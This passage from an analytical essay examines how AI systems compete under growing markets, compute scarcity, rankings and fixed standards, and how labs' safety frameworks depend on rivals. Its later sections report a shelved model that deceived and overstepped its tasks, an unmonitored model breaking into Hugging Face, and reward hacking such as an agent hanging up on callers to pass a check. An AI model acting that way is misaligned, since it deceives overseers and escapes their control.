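The two largest AI developers seem to fit this description. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports their annualized revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. At the end of 2025, annualized revenue was $9 billion for Anthropic and about $21 billion for OpenAI. By August 2026, it had reached $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue nearly doubled even though its share of the two companies' total fell from 70% to 38%.

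*From Firms to Computation* argues that AI systems don't compete for a limited number of promotions. If so, no system has to lose for another to succeed. It also argues that developers can build one successful component into several systems at once, and that a system often becomes more valuable as more people use it.

Three model releases in early 2025 provide some evidence that a new model can gain use without taking it from rivals. *Demand for LLMs* examined these releases on the OpenRouter marketplace. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. After the releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the comparison models visibly lost use. Popular apps also ran several models side by side, so they could adopt one without dropping another.

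But in a growing market, a model can lose demand to a rival even if its use stays level. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025, or roughly 13% a week. If a model would otherwise have grown with the market but stayed level for two weeks after a rival's release, it ended up with 22% less use than it would have had. Some of the new demand may also have come from outside OpenRouter. The data don't cover ChatGPT's own app, so a person who left it to use Gemini through OpenRouter would look like new demand.

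The argument about promotions is also incomplete, because the amount of work is finite even without the limits on hardware. A customer who has given a task to one system rarely pays another to repeat it. If a system becomes more valuable as more people use it, the leader's growth also gives its rivals' customers a reason to switch.

### Two kinds of growth

A market can grow for reasons unrelated to the quality of the systems in it. Suppose a new law requires small businesses to file digital accounts, and demand for AI bookkeepers doubles. The bookkeepers are no better than before, and each one's share of the customers still depends on how it compares with the others.

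In the earlier example, two systems started with 100 copies each, and one's attack on the other left their performance in the ratio 115 to 100. If the number of slots rises from 200 to 400, the attacker gets 400 × 115/215, or about 214 copies, and its rival gets 186. Without the attack, each would get 200.

Both systems have grown a lot, but selection is still completely soft. The attack has moved 14 copies from one to the other, twice as many as with 200 slots. This kind of growth multiplies every outcome by the same number, so it doesn't change how much damage an attack must do before it gives the attacker a net gain in copies. But it makes attacks with a fixed price, such as lawsuits, more tempting, because the same legal fees now win more customers.

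Demand can also grow because the systems improve. Suppose AI bookkeepers become good enough for market stalls that used to keep no accounts. The improvement creates new slots, and an attack that makes a bookkeeper worse destroys some of them. The next table shows the effect of the same attack in a market that would otherwise have 400 slots.

| Softness a | Slots after the attack | Attacker's copies | Rival's copies |
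| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 214 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 379 | 203 | 176 |
| 0 | 358 | 192 | 167 |

The attacker gains three copies instead of 14 when the total depends partly on performance, and loses eight copies when the total is proportional to performance.

### Softness as an elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In the softness formula, the total number of copies is

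T = K · (Σg)^(1−a)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln T = ln K + (1 − a) ln Σg

If K stays the same, a 1% rise in total performance raises the total number of copies by about (1 − a)%. Writing E for this elasticity,

a = 1 − E

For example, if a 10% improvement in performance raises total use by 4%, E is ln 1.04 / ln 1.10, or about 0.4, and softness is about 0.6. An elasticity above 1 makes softness negative, so when one system improves, its rivals gain copies. This could happen if cautious companies decided to try AI after seeing an impressive coding assistant and bought from several developers.

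Growth that isn't caused by better performance changes K, so we can't infer a market's softness from its growth rate. Suppose use rises by 56% in a year in which performance improves by 10%. Treating all of that growth as a response to performance would give an elasticity of 4.7. But suppose developers didn't release that year's new models in a similar country, and use there still rose by 50%. The improvement then accounts for a factor of only 1.56/1.50, or 1.04, and softness is about 0.6 again.

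You and Bye similarly distinguish progress, when models get better, from diffusion, when more people adopt existing ones. They expect that diffusion would keep revenue growing for a while even if progress stopped. They also suggest that the surge of 2026 may have begun when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025. If so, the elasticity isn't constant, because a small improvement near such a threshold can open up much more new work than a bigger one elsewhere.

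The closest evidence on elasticity comes from prices, since a price cut gives customers more work per dollar. Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run price elasticities just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If that held for the whole market, softness would be about zero. However, cutting one model's price also draws users from its rivals, so a single model's elasticity overstates how much total use grows. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, though people used some models for far more tasks once they became very cheap and fast. Many other nearly free models attracted little use because they weren't reliable enough or didn't suit a particular job.

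Calculating softness from revenue can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one developer halves its price and its customers double their use. Its revenue stays the same, and so does everyone else's. Total performance has risen but total revenue hasn't, so selection looks completely soft even though no rival has lost a customer. Counting tasks or tokens avoids this mistake.

### Usage, revenue and price

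The AI market has grown enormously by every broad measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate that AI systems worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and that this has been growing roughly tenfold a year. Google alone reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. The token figures in the following table come from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Anthropic's revenue figures come from Blodget's *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026), and OpenAI's come from You and Bye and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

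| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens a week on OpenRouter | 5 trillion (spring 2025) | 31 trillion (May 2026) |
| Tokens a day in China | 30 trillion (mid-2025) | 180 trillion (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $4.8 billion (first quarter of 2026) | $16.8 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $13 billion (August 2025) | $50 billion (November 2026) |

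Token counts exaggerate the growth in tasks. On OpenRouter, a request from an AI agent uses about 15 times as many tokens as one from a person, and agents overtook people as the main source of traffic around February 2026. A customer who switches a job from a chatbot to an agent can therefore use many times more tokens for the same work.

Revenue growth has recently slowed. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, but Blodget calculates that it barely grew from month to month between July and September. The companies also count revenue differently. An earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI included sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously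 reported*).

Meanwhile, prices have fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell about a thousandfold. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if revenue stayed flat for two months, it would pay for about 50% more work of the same quality at the end than at the start. The actual increase at OpenAI was probably smaller, because many customers spend the savings on more capable models.

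*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also found that the market has become much less concentrated, which makes attacks less profitable even if selection stays soft. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Since the index equals 10,000/N for N equal companies, this is equivalent to going from about 2.2 equal companies to 4.8. With a fixed number of slots, the damage from an attack on one rival would have had to exceed 1.2 times the attacker's cost at first, and 3.8 times later, for the attack to be profitable. These numbers are rough because shares were estimated indirectly, without data on sales volumes.

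### Share, use and displacement

Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to more than half in early 2026. Other models lost nearly half of the market, but their use still grew because total use rose so much. OpenRouter handled 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 and about 30 trillion in May 2026, so half of the later total is three times all of the earlier one.

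Neither number shows how many tokens the Chinese models took from the others. If no Chinese model had existed, the other models would have handled the same 15 trillion tokens under completely hard selection, and all 31 trillion under completely soft selection. The observed share and use would be the same in both cases.

OpenAI's flat revenue is just as ambiguous. The company may have kept the same customers, who spent the same amount, or it may have lost many to Anthropic and replaced them with new ones. Data on what individual customers bought from each company over time would help to distinguish these possibilities. OpenRouter has some of this data, but the 31 trillion tokens it handles each week are only about 1% of estimated worldwide use.

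### Chips, power and rationed access

Better AI systems can create new uses only if there is enough computing capacity to serve them. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that a popular new app can increase demand tenfold within days, while expanding chip production takes about two years and building a data center takes 18 to 36 months. Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year. If demand grew tenfold in that year, it would outgrow supply by a factor of nearly three. Epoch AI stresses that its estimates are very uncertain, partly because much of the growth in tokens may come from small, cheap models.

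Several inputs were scarce at once:

- **Chips:** TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion. Its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*
- **Memory:** The price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, as *is the ai compute crunch here* reports. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described shortages of memory and chip packaging that affected cloud prices and access to AI chips.
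- **Power and labor:** *is the ai compute crunch here* also expected shortages of electricity and construction workers to delay many data centers.

Companies responded by rationing access. Anthropic reduced users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Google limited several clients' use of Gemini, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta, which had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of its work to its own model, Muse Spark.

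A shortage of servers makes competition soft even while demand grows. Suppose the world has 200 servers, and customers want enough work to fill 240 of them this year and 400 next year. If nobody can add servers in time, the total stays at 200, and a developer can get another server only if somebody else goes without it. Better systems lengthen the queue but don't increase the number of servers, so the elasticity is zero and softness is 1.

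Bidding usually determines which developers go without servers. If developer A earns $30,000 a month from each server and developer B earns $20,000, A can afford a rent above $20,000 and B can't. B would profit at a rent of $15,000, so it would have kept its servers if A had been less successful. The podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) argues that these two companies will win most of the world's compute this way, because they earn more from it than anyone else.

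Winning customers and securing chips also reinforce each other. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 60% of its revenue. A developer that loses customers this year can therefore bid for fewer chips next year. OpenAI saw its rival's shortage as an opportunity. *The Compute Crunch* describes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" and linked it to usage limits and poor reliability.

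Once developers have divided up the chips, however, competition for customers can become harder for a while. While every service is full, a company that damages a rival's reputation gains only a longer queue, but one that outbids the rival for servers gains capacity. Muse Spark could benefit from Gemini's limits only because Meta had the means to run it.

A developer can also serve more people with the chips it has. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If two developers have 50 servers each and one learns to handle twice as many customers per server, it can take people off the waiting list without taking any from its rival. As long as the waiting list lasts, selection is soft for servers but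 hard for customers.

### When growth slows

Signs of demand were mixed in late 2026. Amazon's cloud business had largely sold its big blocks of capacity through 2027 and had allocated part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Yet The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups had committed to too many servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rental price for one generation of Nvidia chips by almost 30%.

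These reports can all be true, because companies that want a huge block of servers for three years buy in a different market from those that want a few for a month. *Ways to think about token pricing* had argued in July that the shortage would pass, because more than a trillion dollars' worth of data centers was coming and the surge in demand had come mostly from a single use, software development.

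Displacement is easier to see when combined revenue grows more slowly. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold, while OpenAI's share of it fell from 70% to 38%. The table shows what the same fall in share would have meant for OpenAI at lower growth rates.

| Growth in combined revenue | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5-fold | $21 billion → $40 billion |
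| Twofold | $21 billion → $23 billion |
| 1.5-fold | $21 billion → $17 billion |
| None | $21 billion → $11 billion |

OpenAI would have shrunk if combined revenue had grown by less than 84%. You and Bye describe a typical slowdown in which an industry's growth falls from 200% a year to 100%, then 50%, and eventually between 20% and 30%. At 50% growth, a company that lost more than a third of its share in a year would shrink. Selection might be no softer than during the boom, but the losers would have to cut staff or close.

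When growth slows, companies also start competing for customers instead of chips. Servers ordered during the boom keep arriving for two or three years, and their owners need customers to use them. Suppose two services each have 100 servers but only enough customers to fill 75. If one spreads a rumor that drives away a fifth of the other's customers, it can serve all of them on its idle servers, which it couldn't have done during the shortage because all its servers were in use.

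To keep servers from rivals, companies may also rent more than they need, much as an animal with a super-territory keeps land from its neighbors. The spare servers that startups were trying to rent out in 2026 are weak evidence of this, because overoptimistic forecasts explain them equally well. A company trying to keep servers from its rivals would also be unlikely to offer its spare ones for rent, since a rival could take them.

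## Choosing between ranking and a fixed standard

The people who run a selection can often choose the rule for filling the slots, though they can't control how fast a market grows. Developers choose which prompts to keep, buyers choose vendors, evaluators decide how to report results, and regulators decide what companies may release. Their basic choice is whether to rank the candidates or hold each one to a fixed standard. They can also pick more winners, divide the contest into niches, or rank only the candidates that meet a minimum.

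### Why rank?

Ranking works even when nobody knows how hard the test is. Suppose a company will buy any AI agent that scores at least 65 on a set of tasks. Three agents would score 80, 70 and 60 on an ordinary set, but this year's set is 20 points harder. They score 60, 50 and 40, so they all fail. A ranking would put them in the same order on both sets.

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares piece rates, which pay workers for what they produce, with tournaments, which pay them prizes according to rank. It shows that a tournament with the right prizes can produce the same effort as the best piece rate if workers don't mind risk. The tournament may also be cheaper, because it is often easier to see which of two people did better than to measure how much each one did. Arena's voters likewise pick the better of two answers without having to score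 each one.

In a simple version of the model, a contestant's score is

score = e + u + v

Here e is the contestant's effort, u is its own luck, and v is anything that affects all contestants equally, such as a hard test. The winner depends only on the difference between the scores, so v cancels out.

Suppose two equally good bidders compete for a $1 million contract, and the difference in their luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one bidder improves by a point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 54%, which is worth about $40,000. Under a pass mark of 75, a bidder sure to score 80 would gain nothing from another point. Ranking therefore keeps pressure on bidders to improve beyond the minimum, but only when the contest is close. If one bidder leads by 30 points, another point is worth only about $400 to the leader and $500 to its rival.

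*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that comparing workers is useful only when their results give information about conditions they share. Otherwise, comparison just makes one worker's pay depend on another's luck. Even with shared conditions, a full ranking may be unnecessary, because the other workers' average result can contain all the useful information.

Using an average also weakens the motive for sabotage. Suppose a buyer compares each of ten agents with the average of the other nine. An agent that improves by one point gains a full point relative to that average, but an agent that lowers one rival's score by a point gains only a ninth of a point. It would have to lower all nine rivals' scores by a point to gain as much as it would by improving one point.

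### Sabotage in tournaments

Taking a point from the only rival for the $1 million contract is worth $40,000, the same as gaining a point, so a bidder that cares only about winning will do whichever is cheaper. Lazear made this argument about workers in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's encourages both hard work and sabotage, so a firm whose workers can easily hurt one another may do better with more equal pay.

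In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had participants prepare envelopes for mailing and, in some sessions, review one another's output. Participants were more likely to sabotage each other's results in a tournament than under piece rates. Because they expected sabotage, they also worked less. The tournament increased effort only when participants couldn't affect one another's results.

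When developers search for a prompt by testing each one separately, no prompt can lower another's score, so ranking does little harm. Ranking is more dangerous when candidate systems can vote, file complaints, post reviews or attack one another's servers.

### Measuring progress with a fixed panel

A ranking always produces a winner, even if every candidate is getting worse. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) faced this problem in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, when they evolved prompts for a negotiating game. Two AI agents exchanged six messages to divide a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

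Each population contained 12 prompts. In every generation, the program scored each prompt by its results against five of the others. It then created two new prompts, each by merging one prompt with material from another, and removed two old ones. Low-ranked prompts were the most likely to be removed. These scores can rank the prompts, but they "cannot certify progress", because if all the prompts improve, their opponents improve too.

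The researchers therefore also tested the prompts against a reference panel of six prompts from the first generation. They never changed the panel or used its results to decide which prompts survived.

But a rising average against the panel isn't enough to show progress either. The program could raise the average without improving any prompt, by replacing the worst of the original prompts with copies of the best one. Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as successful only if its final average beat the best original prompt's score of 0.771.

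| How the program made new prompts | Average score, start → end | Runs that beat 0.771 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added short rules based on another prompt's behavior | 0.65 → 0.850 | 3 of 3 |
| Pasted in another prompt's replies | 0.65 → 0.835 | 3 of 3 |
| Rewrote the whole prompt | 0.66 → 0.738 | 0 of 3 |

The average rose under all three methods, so the third would have looked successful without the stricter test. Its new prompts were on average no better than the ones they came from. The two successful methods reduced variety. By the end, between five and ten of the 12 prompts in each run were copies of another prompt. The evidence covers only one model, one game and three runs per method.

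The panel measured progress but didn't change the selection rule, so a prompt that could harm its rivals would still have gained from doing so. A buyer could go further and use a fixed panel to set the standard. Suppose a retired agent that normally scores 70 gets only 50 on the new tasks. The buyer can lower the pass mark by the same amount, from 65 to 45. The agents that scored 60 and 50 now pass and the one that scored 40 fails, just as on the ordinary tasks. This corrects for a hard test, as ranking does, but no candidate can gain by making another look worse. It works only if the new tasks lower the candidates' scores by as much as they lower the retired agent's.

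Chong and colleagues kept ranking because a fixed test stops being useful for selection once every candidate passes it. Competition against current rivals gets harder as those rivals improve.

### Two fixed standards in use

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients have paid people to do. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

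The index shows that the best agent went from matching the professional on one project in 40 to about two in five, whereas a ranking would show only that a different agent had come first. An agent's score also stays the same when a competitor improves. Evaluators who want to keep this advantage should publish the scores prominently, because a customer who buys only the top-scoring agent is still selecting by rank. However, comparisons with professional work are expensive, and the index will stop distinguishing agents once they match people on nearly every project.

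OpenAI used a fixed standard to stop a release. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions.

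*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If OpenAI had ranked its models by capability alone, GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have come first. OpenAI canceled it because of how it behaved, not because another model beat it.

Such standards can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from stricter security, along with a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. New monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

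A standard also fails if nobody applies it to the right systems. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### A standard on the wrong measure

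A fixed standard can select for bad traits even if it removes the reward for harming rivals. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a fixed limit on what agents could afford to write helped cause accuracy to collapse. A related problem in AI training is reward hacking, which OpenAI defines as finding ways to get high rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

Suppose a phone company keeps every AI agent that finishes 90% of its calls within five minutes. An agent can pass by hanging up on difficult callers. No rival loses its place as a result, but the company will end up with more agents that hang up on callers.

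Ranking agents by call length could be worse, because an agent might have to keep shortening its calls to stay ahead of others doing the same. Under the fixed standard, an agent that already passes gains nothing by hanging up on more people.

A standard can also fail to select for the trait its designers want. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023), robots had to meet a criterion to reproduce. Predators evolved to catch prey more effectively, but the prey never became significantly better than chance at escaping. The researchers suspect that the prey's criterion caused this and suggest basing it on specific behaviors.

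The best protection is a second measure that isn't used for selection. The phone company could call back a random sample of customers and ask whether the agent had solved their problem. If more agents pass each month while more customers are dissatisfied, the standard measures the wrong thing.

Chong and colleagues ran a similar check on the method that pasted in another prompt's replies, because those replies answered three of the eight test situations and that alone might have explained why the method worked. The new prompts moved just as far toward the other prompt's behavior on the five situations the program hadn't used in the merge, so the change in behavior was real.

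### Letting everything above a minimum reproduce

Some methods in evolutionary computing replace competition for the top ranks with a minimal criterion, a standard that a candidate must meet to reproduce. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a version with two populations, such as mazes and programs that try to solve them. Members of each population can reproduce if they meet a standard that involves the other population. A program that solves a maze slowly can therefore qualify alongside one that solves it quickly. But programs are under no pressure to get better at mazes they can already solve.

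*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) tested a minimum quality standard on programs that design houses for a game. The search favored novel designs. Without the minimum, average fitness dropped after the first generation and stayed low, averaging 0.033. With it, average fitness rose slowly and began to level off around generation 500. The minimum made the houses somewhat less novel, but its exact level made little difference.

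The minimum kept quality from collapsing without forcing every house toward one ideal design. Selection was still partly soft, because novelty was measured against other houses, so a design could become less likely to reproduce as others started to resemble it.

A minimum can turn into a ranking if it rises with the candidates' scores. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method whose minimum starts at the lowest possible score, so every candidate passes. The minimum then rises according to the population's scores and never falls. A setting determines how high its target is, from a level that every candidate meets to one that only the best meets. A buyer who sets the pass mark at the median score of the current bids is also ranking the bidders. About half will fail however good they are, and each can gain if the others do badly.

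### Safety standards that depend on rivals

An AI company's safety standards can also depend on what its competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include provisions about rivals' actions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may change its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

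Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires a score of 80, and its new model's safeguards score 70. OpenAI would have to hold the model back. If a rival then released an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 60, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 70 and release its own, provided it met the other conditions. The same model would now pass because a rival's safeguards are weaker, which makes its release partly a matter of soft selection.

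The condition about overall risk is also relative. The more danger other companies have already created, the less one more release may seem to add. If several companies reason this way in turn, each increase can look small even though the total is large.

Anthropic's policy has become more relative over time. Before 2026, it committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Semafor reports that Anthropic then dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, and that an executive questioned unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

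| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model | Delay if necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
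| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second and third commitments can raise Anthropic's standard when its rivals improve. But the second doesn't apply if even one competitor has weak safety measures.

The policy leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious than this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the reverse situation in August, with OpenAI pausing some work on its models while Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down.

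Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the responsible developer will lose its ability to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends partly on how soft selection is, so measuring how much business rivals gain during a pause would help show how much a cautious company loses by pausing. Even if rivals gained no business, they could still release dangerous models and move ahead in research.

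A shared standard would avoid the problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they exceed agreed levels of capability. OpenAI hasn't specified the first level or how a developer would pass the check. If a regulator enforced such a rule, a careless company would fail the check instead of giving its rivals a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

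### Comparing the options

Each design has its own costs and its own warning signs:

| Design | Reward for harming a rival | Main cost | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Up to the full value of a place | Encourages sabotage and doesn't measure progress | Winners do no better on a fixed test |
| Fixed standard | None, if there is room for everyone who passes | Requires a good measure and the right pass mark | Nearly everyone passes or fails, or those who pass do poor work |
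| More winners | The value of the last winning place | Weaker winners and more suppliers to manage | The additional winners contribute little |
| Separate niches | None between niches, but possibly more within them | Some places go to weaker systems | A niche's winner does its job worse than systems excluded from the niche |
| Ranking above a minimum | High among those that pass, with an added reward for disqualifying a rival | Some places may stay empty | Buyers keep lowering the minimum to fill places |

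Having more winners reduces the motive for sabotage only if each winning place is worth less or there is room for everyone. If a buyer replaces one $10 million contract with five $2 million contracts, a company can gain at most $2 million by sabotaging a rival. If the buyer awards five $10 million contracts, the company in sixth place can still gain $10 million by sabotaging the company in fifth.

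Niches preserve variety, as in MAP-Elites, but they also reduce the number of rivals each system faces. When 100 equal systems compete for fixed slots, an attack must do more than 99 times as much damage as the attacker loses by making it to benefit the attacker. If the organizers split the systems into 50 contests of two, the damage only has to exceed the attacker's loss. Each niche should therefore contain several competitors or use a fixed standard instead of a contest.

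Ranking above a minimum is often the practical choice for a buyer who can use only one system. It keeps up the pressure to improve and lets the buyer reject every bid if none is good enough. But the minimum matters only if the buyer can go without a system. A company that urgently needs its phones answered may accept an agent that falls below its minimum.

When more candidates pass than there are places, the buyer can also draw lots. If ten companies pass and compete for two contracts, each has a 20% chance. Disqualifying one rival raises a company's chance only to 22%, whereas under a ranking it could make the third-placed company certain to win. By drawing lots, the buyer gives up the chance to choose the best candidate, but this matters little when the differences between candidates are mostly luck, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.
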